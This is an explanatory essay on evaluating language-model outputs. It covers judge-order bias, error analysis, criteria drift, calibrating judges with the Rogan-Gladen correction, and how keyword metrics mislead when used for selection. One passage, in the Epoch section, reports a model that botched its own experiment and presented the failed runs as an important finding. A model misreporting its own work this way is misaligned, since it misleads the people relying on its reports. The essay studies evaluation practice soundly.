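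The judges saw each pair twice, once in each order. The two best judges, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, were right in 86% to 88% of individual showings, but were right in both orders for only 78% to 79% of pairs. The older Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of showings and in both orders for 43% of pairs. So the best judges were right in only one order for about one pair in six, and Opus 4.6 for nearly half. In one case, a judge called the exclusion of certain failures a red flag when it read the original plan first, but praised the same exclusion when it read the original second.

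The pairs were unusually hard because Ebadian and colleagues removed those that a panel of models solved in both orders. Human reviewers also found some faulty items, and an estimated 86% of the pairs are valid. Ordinary comparisons should therefore show smaller effects.

The usual remedy for a judge's sensitivity to order is to ask twice with the order swapped, then average the two results or accept only a verdict that holds both times. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, averaged over both orders. Swapping the proposals changed the judges' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. For Fable 5 the average change was about 4 points, no more than when it judged the same order again. Judges with larger shifts tended to be less accurate even after averaging, which suggests that sensitivity to order is partly a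 symptom of poor judgement, which averaging can't fix. Grading each answer separately against a list of criteria avoids the ordering problem.

Length can distort a nugget score even if the judge makes no mistakes. An extra sentence can add a nugget but can't remove one, so a system that writes down everything it retrieved tends to get high recall. TREC's 400-word limit restrains this. Dietz and colleagues also report nugget density, the number of nuggets covered divided by the number of sentences, which falls when an answer is padded.

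A judge asked for an overall preference may also mistake detail for quality. The plans in *Tampered ML* were almost equal in length, yet Ebadian and colleagues found that judges favoured flawed plans that seemed more specific, transparent or conventional. One judge preferred a plan because it openly disclosed that information leaked into the experiment. Such details have less influence when the judge checks for a particular fact.

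Judges can also favour text like their own. Dietz cites Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2024), who documented this bias, and argues that a stronger judge would not fix it, because the problem comes from using the same approach to write and to grade. A judge that shares the writer's approach may reward whatever "sounds like what an LLM would write".

A judge from a different developer may help, though models from different companies can share training data and tendencies. Human-written criteria help more because the judge no longer decides what a good answer contains, but nugget scores can still inflate when developers build systems around them. The bias should matter more when the shop compares different models, or a model with its human staff, than when it compares two prompts for the same model, where both sets of replies come from that model.

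### Judgements that experts find hard

*TASTE* shows how judges perform when there is no policy page or reference answer to check against. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten AI safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores.

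The best model, Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers. Most of the other models were close to chance. Because there were so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points.

The human labels also took a lot of work. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering raised agreement. Averaging opinions gave no improvement when Baig and colleagues tried it. About a sixth of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which discussion can correct.

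Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well each proposal answered its motivating question, which the rubric told judges not to do. This happened on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those pairs by an average of 17 points. Clear criteria also helped, as Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' rubric and 60% with it.

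A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement at LessWrong, an online forum, objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The models might do better with more time or web search, but so might the researchers, whose preferences could change. The labels record which project experienced people preferred after a short discussion, not which would have succeeded.

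Most of what the shop needs to grade is easier than this. A judge given the returns policy can check whether a reply states the right deadline. Deciding which of two accurate refusals is kinder is closer to the *TASTE* problem, so the shop should first find out whether its own staff agree on the answer.

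## The case for starting from people's judgement of real failures

A model judge can only apply the criteria people give it. The rubric for the five-week customer was easy to write because the example began with a known mistake. A developer writing a rubric for a new assistant has no such mistake to start from, and may list general qualities such as accuracy, clarity and politeness. The assistant could have all of these and still annoy customers by asking for an order number they gave two messages earlier.

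On this view, criteria should come from people who know the domain and have read what the system did. Its strongest form is that nobody can write good criteria beforehand, because the failures depend on the particular model, documents and customers. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write a rubric before looking at any data. *Evals* (2024), notes from a consultation about a text-message app for people who look after relatives, identifies the same problem in that project, where the developer had started with metrics.

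### Error analysis, step by step

The usual method is error analysis, which Husain and Shankar (2025) describe in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*. They teach a course on testing AI products, and they adapted part of the method from qualitative research. It has four steps:

1. Collect transcripts that represent how people use the system. A team with no users yet can generate synthetic conversations.
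2. Have a domain expert read them and write free-form notes on what went wrong. Beginners should note only the first failure in each transcript, because one early error can cause several later ones.
3. Group similar notes into categories and count the transcripts in each.
4. Keep reading until new transcripts stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the existing categories.

Suppose the shop's returns manager reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts and finds failures in 34 of them:

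| First failure in the transcript | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Retrieved the returns policy for the wrong country | 14 |
| Asked for an order number the customer had already given | 9 |
| Announced a refund that the database does not contain | 6 |
| Counted the 30 days from the order date instead of delivery | 4 |
| Took a joke for a complaint | 1 |

The first four failures recur, so each should have a grader. Code can check which country's policy the assistant retrieved, compare the announced refund with the database and recalculate the deadline. A model judge can check whether the assistant asked for something it already knew. The joke doesn't need a grader unless it happens again. None of these graders would measure politeness, which a rubric written in advance would probably have included.

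The counts understate later failures. If the assistant retrieved the wrong policy and was then rude about it, the manager recorded only the retrieval error. Fixing retrieval and reading a fresh sample will expose the failures that were missed. The counts also don't measure harm, and the six imaginary refunds may cost the shop more than the nine repeated questions. Anthropic advises teams to turn user-reported failures into tests and to set priorities by their effect on users.

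Reading random transcripts can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 random transcripts (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the shop already knows that revealing a customer's card number would be a disaster, it should write a check for it on the first day, without waiting for an example. The rule about recurring failures suits ordinary mistakes better than catastrophic ones.

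A language model agent can do some of the reading. Husain and Shankar recommend that the expert annotate at least 30 transcripts before looking at any of the agent's suggestions. The agent can then search the remaining transcripts for likely examples of the same failures, which the expert accepts or rejects. They suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied transcripts, and the expert doesn't have to read all of them in full. But once the agent chooses transcripts because they look faulty, the failure counts no longer estimate how often each failure happens.

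Grouping the notes is riskier to delegate to a model. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* gives the example of users who keep mentioning "lag". A model may file their complaints under "performance issues", so the team never notices that slow replies are a recurring problem. The page recommends letting a model propose groups only after a person has made notes on 30 to 50 transcripts, and reviewing every group it proposes.

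### Criteria that change while people grade

A small study of developers in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence that people discover their criteria by grading. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps a developer create graders for one prompt. GPT-4 suggests yes-or-no criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. A model then writes several candidate graders for each criterion, as Python code or as prompts for a judge. While the candidates run, the developer marks a sample of outputs good or bad.

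EvalGen ranks candidate graders higher when they fail the outputs the developer marked bad and pass the ones marked good. To save time, the developer gives each output a single mark instead of one per criterion. EvalGen treats a good output as meeting every criterion, so failing a good output lowers a candidate's rank. A final report card shows how well each chosen grader agrees with the developer's marks.

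Nine practitioners who used language models in real products tried the tool on a task adapted from a real prompt. They could accept suggested criteria, write their own or begin by grading at least five outputs. They generally supported the approach but ran into a circular problem, because they needed criteria to grade the outputs but learned what their criteria were by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Participants who had graded first still refined their criteria as they graded more, and went back to change earlier marks. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen.

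The shop's returns manager might pass nine replies that tell late customers to contact the courier, then remember on the tenth that the courier never helps with returns and decide the advice is a fault. Her first nine marks would then be wrong by her own standard. If she doesn't correct them, a judge calibrated on her marks will look less accurate than it is when it correctly fails those replies.

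Nine people working on one task can show that criteria change, but not that the later criteria are better. A tired reader may become stricter or more lenient for no good reason, and someone who has read fifty mediocre replies may start to accept them. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can *completely* determine criteria before people judge outputs, which leaves room for writing some of them beforehand. Anthropic recommends writing tests for planned abilities before an agent has them. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about an unusual case, and they have to settle it to write the test. The shop knew without transcripts that its assistant must state the right deadline, but needed them to learn about the order numbers.

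Later work tries to manage the drift. Dietz argues that it makes a benchmark unreliable, since labels from the start and end of a session follow different standards. Dietz's annotation tool previews matching outputs to limit the drift. The tool that Husain describes checks earlier transcripts each time the reader identifies a new kind of failure. Both remedies are sensible, but neither Dietz nor Husain reports how much they reduce drift.

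They disagree with EvalGen's design, which can suggest criteria before the developer has read anything. Dietz's warning that people tend to approve a model's proposals applies here. Husain and Shankar's step of reading 30 transcripts unaided is a partial safeguard, because the expert forms an opinion before seeing any suggestions.

### Experts' standards in practice

Descript, whose agent helps people edit videos, built its tests around three criteria, which Anthropic quotes as "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". Staff first graded by hand. Model judges now apply criteria that the product team defined, and people periodically check the judges' verdicts. Descript regularly runs one set of tests to measure quality and another to check that what used to work still does. A standard helpfulness rubric would probably have left out "don't break things", but an agent that makes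 the requested edit and also deletes a scene has damaged the video, even if the result is polished.

The research group Epoch AI judged whole pieces of work by its own staff's standards. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average.

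Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it. Their examples show what an experienced reader can notice. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. That report could have passed a checklist that required an experiment, results and a key finding.

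Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises benchmark results. The index ranks models against one another, so a top rank does not show that a model's work is good enough to use. Small gaps in score may not matter for such work either. Mantell and Stewart report that in October the index scored GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166, but the two were roughly tied when graded by hand.

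The October test had only 11 tasks, so one or two unusual ones could noticeably change a model's average. The standards also came from a single organisation.

### Calibrating a judge on labelled examples

People can't mark every output by hand, so the usual compromise is for experts to mark a sample and for a model judge to mark the rest. Comparing the two sets of marks on the sample gives two rates:

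- True-pass rate = good replies that the judge passes ÷ all good replies
- True-fail rate = bad replies that the judge fails ÷ all bad replies

Suppose a judge has a true-pass rate of 0.95 and a true-fail rate of 0.60. If 80 of 100 replies are good, the judge agrees with the experts on 88 of them (76 good and 12 bad). Despite this fairly high agreement, it passes 8 of the 20 bad replies, and a judge that passed every reply would still agree with the experts on 80.

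The two rates make it possible to correct the judge's overall score. The judge passes most of the good replies and some of the bad ones:

Observed pass rate = true share of good replies × true-pass rate + share of bad replies × (1 − true-fail rate)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests, and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to model judges:

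Corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate + true-fail rate − 1) ÷ (true-pass rate + true-fail rate − 1)

If the judge above passes 80% of the shop's replies, the corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or about 73%, so the raw score is about seven points too high.

This judge's raw score is too high when fewer than about 89% of replies are good. Above that, it is too low, because wrongly failed good replies outnumber wrongly passed bad ones. The raw score also understates improvements. If the share of good replies rises from 70% to 80%, the score rises by only 5.5 points, because it changes by the real change multiplied by the formula's denominator, 0.55. If a judge passes good and bad replies equally often, the denominator is 0, and the score contains no information about quality for a correction to recover.

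The two rates are also estimates, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose the shop measured its judge on 100 good and 100 bad replies, then ran it on 1,000 new ones. Their method gives a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.82 around the estimate of 0.73. Running the judge on more replies barely narrows the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an interval less than 10 points wide needs about 200 labels even with an unlimited number of judged outputs. They also propose labelling ten examples of each kind first, then using the early error rates to decide which kind needs more labels.

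The labelled sample can have a different proportion of good replies from the test set, because the formula uses separate rates for good and bad replies. But the judge must make mistakes at the same rates on both sets. Suppose the shop changes its prompt and the new replies are no better, but the bad ones sound more convincing, so the judge's true-fail rate drops from 0.60 to 0.50. The raw score rises from 0.80 to 0.83. Correcting it with the old rates gives 0.78, up from 0.73, so the correction increases the false gain from three points to five.

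*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration between models by default. If the judge performs clearly better on one model's outputs than on another's, that is a strong sign that each model needs its own labels. The paper also found that when two models are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

Developers should measure the rates on examples they did not use when writing the judge's prompt. Otherwise, if they edited the prompt until the judge matched the experts' marks, the judge will seem more accurate than it is. Even with accurate rates, the formula corrects only the average. It doesn't identify which of the 800 replies the judge passed are bad, so a system trained on the individual verdicts is still rewarded for the bad ones.

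### The price of experts, and their disagreements

Reading 100 transcripts at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours, and labelling 200 replies for calibration at two minutes each takes almost seven more. Most teams can spare that time, and it is less than they would need to write nuggets for 100 questions. Marking all 3,000 answers from a configuration search at two minutes each would take 100 hours, and the next search would need another 100. Experts' time is therefore better spent finding criteria and checking judges than scoring candidates. The team still has to go back to the transcripts when the model, the prompt or the customers change.

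Disagreement between experts is harder to resolve by spending more money. Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or that some fixed procedure has settled their differences, and their formula uses the result as the truth. Husain and Shankar prefer to have one expert, a "benevolent dictator", write the notes. This gives the team a single standard, but if the returns manager has an eccentric view of what counts as rude, a well-calibrated judge will reproduce it.

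Anthropic's test for a good task is that two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict. The shop can try this by having two members of staff mark the same 100 replies. Raw agreement overstates how well their judgements match, because if each passes 80% of the replies, they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement that corrects for this. If they agree on 84 replies, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

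If the two disagree mainly because the criterion is vague, rewriting it will help. "Is the reply kind?" could become "Does the reply acknowledge that the parcel was late?" Some disagreements will remain because the two people want different things from the assistant. The shop then has to decide what the assistant should do, and averaging their marks would hide the disagreement. Until it decides, the criterion is a poor target for optimisation.

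### Customers' ratings as a cheaper substitute

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are an easy way to collect judgements from the people the assistant is meant to help. Anthropic notes that such feedback often correlates with a product's goals and reveals problems nobody anticipated. But few users leave any, those who do are not a random sample, and they rarely explain what went wrong. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, add that ratings are often too scarce in prototypes and too slow to arrive for optimisation, so they generate graders from small sets of human feedback instead.

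Customers rate how welcome an answer is, before they can check whether it is true, and collecting more ratings would not fix this. The five-week customer will probably press thumbs-up on "Good news, your refund is on its way" and may press thumbs-down on a correct and courteous refusal. If the shop chose prompts by these ratings, it would favour assistants that promise refunds. EvalGen uses the same two buttons, but the person pressing them is a developer who can see the prompt and the input data, and has no refund at stake.

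Before relying on the ratings, the shop can measure this effect by having staff mark a sample of rated replies for correctness and count how many of the wrong ones customers liked. Even if customers liked many of them, the ratings are still useful for choosing which conversations to read, and Husain and Shankar list sorting by user feedback among the ways to find failures. But staff who read only the thumbs-down conversations will miss those where a customer liked being told about a refund that doesn't exist, so some of the transcripts should always come from a random sample.

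## What keyword matching gets wrong, and what choosing by it does

Having a program search replies for the words a good reply should contain can save the shop hours of reading transcripts, but it can also score replies wrongly. In a constructed example, a customer's headphones failed after 40 days. The shop gives refunds for only 30 days, but a one-year warranty covers free repair. The check ignores capitals and gives one point each for "refund", "30 days", "receipt" and "warranty".

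| Reply | Helpful? | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| A. "It's too late to get your money back, but we'll repair them free, as we cover faults for a year. Just post them to us with your order number." | Yes | 0 of 4 |
| B. "Please see our help pages: refund, 30 days, receipt, warranty." | No | 4 of 4 |
| C. "Your warranty extends the usual 30 days, so send us your receipt and we'll refund you in full." | No | 4 of 4 |
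| D. "The 30 days for a refund have passed, but your warranty covers a free repair. Please send the headphones with your receipt." | Yes | 4 of 4 |

Reply C ties for first even though it promises money the shop doesn't owe, while Reply A, which tells the customer what to do, comes last. A longer keyword list doesn't solve the problem. Adding "repair" would reduce C's score to 4 of 5, but B could simply include that word too, and A would still be last with 1 of 5.

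### What selection does to the average

Now let the shop select replies in proportion to their keyword scores, for example by copying high-scoring replies into the prompt as examples to imitate. Call the keyword score *w*, from 0 to 1, and let *V* be 1 for a helpful reply and 0 for an unhelpful one. E means the average over the four replies before selection. After selection, each reply's share is proportional to *w*, so the average of *V* becomes E[wV] ÷ E[w]. Subtracting the old average gives the change:

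Change in mean V = E[wV] ÷ E[w] − E[V] = Cov(w, V) ÷ E[w]

Cov(w, V) is the covariance, E[wV] − E[w] × E[V]. It is positive if helpful replies tend to have higher scores and negative if they tend to have lower ones. For the headphones:

- E[w] = (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75
- E[V] = (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5
- E[wV] = (0 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.25
- Cov(w, V) = 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.125
- Change in mean V = −0.125 ÷ 0.75 = −1/6

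The helpful share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, while the mean keyword score rises from 0.75 to 1. Biologists use the same formula, part of the Price equation, to calculate how natural selection changes a trait's average.

Replacing *V* with *w* in the formula gives the change in the score itself. The covariance becomes the variance of *w*, which is positive whenever the replies' scores differ. Selecting by a score then raises that score, even if the replies are getting worse.

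### How a good correlation disappears

The four headphone replies make the check look unusually bad. In ordinary outputs, replies that contain the right words are more often helpful, so the covariance is positive and the first round of selection helps. Imagine 100 early replies from the shop's assistant:

| | All four keywords | None |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 50 | 10 |
| Unhelpful | 5 | 35 |

The correlation between passing the keyword check and being helpful is 0.70, which would satisfy many developers. Keeping only the replies that pass raises the share that are helpful from 60% to 91% (50 of 55). But all 55 have the same score, so the check can't separate the 50 good replies from the 5 bad ones, and selecting by it again would change nothing.

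An optimiser that can write new prompts may make replies less helpful, rather than just stop improving them. Suppose it tries the instruction "Mention the refund, 30 days, the receipt and the warranty in every reply". All 100 replies now pass, which raises the keyword score from 0.55 to 1, so the optimiser keeps the new prompt. But the share of helpful replies falls from 60% to 40%, because some replies recite the terms and never answer the question.

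The correlation of 0.70 was real, but it depended on why the words were there. In the early replies, they appeared mostly because the assistant was explaining the policy, whereas now they appear because the new prompt requires them. The shop could not have foreseen this by measuring the correlation on early replies.

Word metrics can also conflict when they score good outputs. A review, *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), cites Peyrard's 2019 finding that scores from different versions of ROUGE conflict more for highly rated summaries. An optimiser that is working well has to choose between good outputs like these.

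### How far word matching agrees with people

Studies of real answers mostly find a positive but modest relation between word matching and human judgement. The strength of that relation depends heavily on how long the answers are.

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) judged answers from 12 systems to 301 questions that people had typed into Google. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. A second version, with 64 example questions and answers in its prompt, ranked first by human judgement but second to last by exact match, so a team choosing by exact match would have rejected it.

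The model judge in that study also ranked the wrong system first. It chose the version without examples, partly because it accepted 30 answers containing unsupported claims that people had rejected. Over all 12 systems, though, its ranking was much closer to the human one. Kamalloo and colleagues also tested systems on old TREC questions that came with answer patterns. Scoring with these patterns ranked most systems much as people did, so hand-written variants can partly correct for exact match's strictness.

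Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, studied 1,200 answers that four models had written from retrieved passages. People judged 961 correct. Exact match passed only 22% of those, and only 39% reached a token F1 of 0.5. The main cause was length. Among the correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% contained more than the reference answer.

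Token recall, which ignores extra words, did much better. It agreed with people about as well as a GPT-3.5 judge, though less well than a GPT-4 judge. The choice of word metric could also reverse a ranking. On the Google questions, an older model trained on that dataset scored 46.6% by exact match, against 0.6% for Llama 2. By token recall, Llama 2 scored higher, 59.3% to 54.5%.

Exact match passed only 1 of the 239 wrong answers, so Adlakha and colleagues reasonably concentrated on the correct answers it marked wrong. That low rate of false passes is less reassuring for a looser metric such as recall. It is also less reassuring for a system being optimised, because no one had tuned these four models to put the reference's words into wrong answers.

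*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with newer models. They labelled 1,288 answers from eight models to questions about given passages. None of the sampled answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the largest Llama they tested, exactly matched its reference. The model lost marks for differences such as writing "93.5%" where the reference was "93.5". F1 did somewhat better with a lower pass mark, but its best average correlation with human judgements was 0.45, below the weakest judge's 0.65.

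| Study | Measure of agreement | Exact match | Token F1 | Best other word metric | Best model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamalloo and colleagues | Ranking of 12 systems (Kendall's tau) | 0.23 | 0.37 | – | 0.75 |
| Adlakha and colleagues | 1,200 single answers (Spearman) | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.60 (token recall) | 0.67 |
| Ho and colleagues | 1,288 single answers (Pearson) | 0.22 | 0.40 | – | 0.85 |

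The three studies use different statistics, so the figures are comparable along a row but not down a column.

How closely word matching agrees with people also depends on the dataset. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared five systems on two sets of questions. On TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, word matching and human judgement ranked all five systems in the same order. On Natural Questions, the set of Google queries, the two rankings differed at every position, including first place.

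### Where word matching does well

For short answers, the simplest check can be enough. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) graded answers by searching for the reference answer as a substring. A manual audit of 200 random cases found no mistakes, so the true error rate is probably below about 1.5%. The conditions were ideal because the models were told to answer briefly, most questions asked for a single name, and wrong answers usually gave an entirely different name, such as "Birmingham" for "York".

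Two studies from 2026 also found that word metrics did well on longer answers. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, compared word metrics with human grades on at most 45 answers. The correlations were 0.70 for BLEU, 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.72 for METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also gives credit for synonyms. A measure based on sentence embeddings reached only 0.32. Longer answers tended to get higher marks, and controlling for length weakened the correlations but did not remove them. The human graders used the same reference solution as the metrics, which probably raised the agreement. The figures are also imprecise because there were so few answers.

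Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, tested a RAG system on 96 questions about a telecoms company's internal documents. METEOR scores tracked the marks of two human evaluators surprisingly well. But Brabant notes that, as in many such studies, all the answers came from one system. A metric could therefore correlate with human marks just by measuring how easy each question was, because easy questions get better answers on average. A metric that measured only difficulty would give every system the same score, so it would be useless for choosing between them.

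A developer therefore needs to know whether a metric can rank answers to the *same* question. The shop could test this by having staff choose between the current prompt's reply and a new prompt's reply to each question, then counting how often the metric scores their choice higher.

Other results from retrieval systems are less favourable to keyword matching. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026), BLEU, ROUGE and F1 correlated weakly with rankings by people and models, and in some cases higher scores went with worse rankings. The developers of a legal research system, in *All for law and law for all* (2025), dropped ROUGE recall because it penalised correct answers that were worded differently and answers that were shorter but more precise.

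The studies favourable to keyword matching differ from the unfavourable ones mainly in how many acceptable forms an answer can take. A person's name has few, and a graded legal solution has more but may need particular technical terms. In a conversation, almost any wording can be right, and the shop's case is closest to this last kind.

### Changed numbers and negations

Some wrong answers share nearly all their words with the right one. In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026) used a language model to rewrite reference answers, keeping the meaning in some rewrites and changing it in others. They then measured how well each metric separated the two kinds, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the metric scores a random rewrite that kept the meaning higher than a random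 one that changed it. A perfect metric gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

On rewrites involving numbers, token F1 had an AUC of 0.111, far worse than guessing, because it usually gave the bad rewrite the higher score. Changing 100 to 101 alters only one token, while a harmless rewording may alter several. A model-based faithfulness check, which compares the answer with the source passage, reached 0.854 on the same rewrites.

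Negation causes a similar problem. The reply "Your warranty never covers a free repair" contains every word of the reference "Your warranty covers a free repair" and has a token F1 of 0.91.

Comparing embeddings instead of words may not help. In tests by Mehta and colleagues, BERTScore, which compares embeddings of words in their context, was the best type of metric overall. But on negation, its precision and recall versions had AUCs of 0.381 and 0.297, where guessing would give 0.5. A model judge reached 0.695, which is better but still unreliable.

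The test set had only 500 examples across eight kinds of change, and a small model wrote the rewrites, so the exact values may not carry over to real answers. But the direction of the errors is easy to explain, and it matters to the shop because many of its worst replies would get one number or one "not" wrong.

### Correct answers in an unexpected format

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%, partly through fixing faults such as the grader that rejected "96.12". *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), by the benchmark's own team, breaks down the increase. Moving to a less restrictive harness raised the score from 42% to 78%. The team then marked eight more tasks as correct by hand and removed one that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. These corrections brought the score to 95%, adding 17 of the 53 points.

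The original grader allowed for small numerical differences by accepting any answer within a range calculated from the team's three runs of each task. When all three runs gave the same result, the range shrank to almost nothing, and the grader counted harmless rounding as an error. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the grader failed agents that interpreted them in a valid but unexpected way.

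These faults were hard to see when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored about 20% and most failures were real mistakes by the agent. By the time Opus 4.5 reached 78%, most of its remaining failures came from faults in the benchmark. A developer whose system is improving should keep reading the failures, since a growing share of them may be correct answers marked wrong.

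A missing hyphen had a similar effect in a much smaller project. Shrestha's *Building a RAG Evaluation Harness That Actually Catches Problems* describes testing a system that answers questions about a website. For the question "What does Amazon do?", the retriever's top passage was relevant, but the test failed it because it contained "e-commerce" and the keyword was "ecommerce". Ignoring hyphens and spaces raised the measured share of questions with a relevant first passage from 60% to 80%, a difference of one question, as the test had only five answerable questions.

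*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) gives word overlap a more limited role. The benchmark asks for lists of three to ten items. A program uses shared words to pair each item in the answer with an item in the reference, and a model judge then decides whether the two match. "NE Patriots" can therefore count as "New England Patriots", which exact match would reject. Pairing first also saves money, because comparing two ten-item lists takes 10 calls to the judge instead of the 100 needed to check every possible pair. Shared words alone never earn an item credit, though a correct item can still lose credit if the program pairs it wrongly.

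### Choosing a prompt or a method by shared words

Shrestha's project also shows how a keyword score can favour the wrong prompt. The original prompt had an instruction to "prioritise" the retrieved passages and a limit of 400 words. Its answers averaged 219 words and included facts about Amazon that were not in the passages. A stricter prompt restricted the model to the passages and normally to under 150 words.

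| Measure | Original prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 219 | 97 |
| Share of the answer's words found in the passages | 59% | 73% |
| Share of expected keywords found in the answer | 83% | 53% |

A developer choosing by the keyword score would have kept the original prompt. Shrestha concluded that the keyword list suited 200-word answers, and suggested cutting it to the two or three most informative terms per question. The evidence is thin, since the test had few questions and the measure that improved also counts shared words. But the mechanism applies to keyword checks in general, because a longer answer has more chances to include any given word.

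Length also affected the choice between research methods in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a model has made up an answer. To compare detectors, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many have counted an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L score was below a threshold such as 0.3. The study repeated the comparison with labels from a model judge, GPT-4o mini.

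For Mistral 7B's answers to the Google questions, the detector eRank ranked first when scored against the ROUGE labels, with an AUC of 0.925. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times, ranked fourth with 0.836. Against the judge's labels, semantic entropy ranked first with 0.729 and eRank fell to 0.678. The differences were generally smaller for answers by Llama 3.1 8B.

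The study attributes much of the discrepancy to length. ROUGE gives long answers lower scores even when they are correct, so a detector that mainly responds to length can seem to detect errors. Simple rules based on answer length did about as well as some sophisticated detectors. In the study, repeating text changed ROUGE scores without changing any facts.

Three people then labelled 200 answers. The judge's agreement with their labels was 0.723, and ROUGE's was 0.142. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so the gap on ordinary answers would be smaller.

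### IBM's 162 configurations

A larger study at IBM shows how the choice of metric can determine which language model a team deploys. Orbach, Eytan and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Hyper-Parameter Optimization Methods for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested every combination of these settings:

- chunks of 256, 384 or 512 tokens
- no overlap between chunks, or 25%
- three embedding models for the retriever
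- 3, 5 or 10 retrieved chunks
- three generators (the models that write the answers): Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and IBM's Granite 3.1 8B

This makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 configurations. The team ran them all on five datasets and scored the answers by token recall against a reference answer and by Ragas' answer correctness metric, which used GPT-4o mini as the judge.

When the team chose by the judge, the best configuration used Llama on all five datasets. When it chose by token recall, the best configuration always used Granite or Mistral. The averages over each generator's 54 configurations show the same reversal:

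| Dataset | Judge: Granite | Judge: Llama | Judge: Mistral | Recall: Granite | Recall: Llama | Recall: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning papers | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Biomedicine | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia, short answers | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Wikipedia, long answers | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
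| Product documentation | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Llama has the highest average judge score and the lowest recall on every dataset, although on product documentation its recall is lower than Mistral's by too little to show in the table.

Orbach and colleagues explain that token recall doesn't penalise extra words, while the judge's score balances completeness against precision. Under the Ragas formula, a statement in the answer but missing from the reference counts as a false positive.

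The prompts probably widened the gap. Llama's prompt limited answers to 150 words, while Granite's asked for a detailed answer. Mistral's asked the model to mention all possibilities if the answer came from different documents. A 150-word limit for Granite might have changed the result. Because the study gave each model a different prompt, it doesn't justify ranking the three models themselves.

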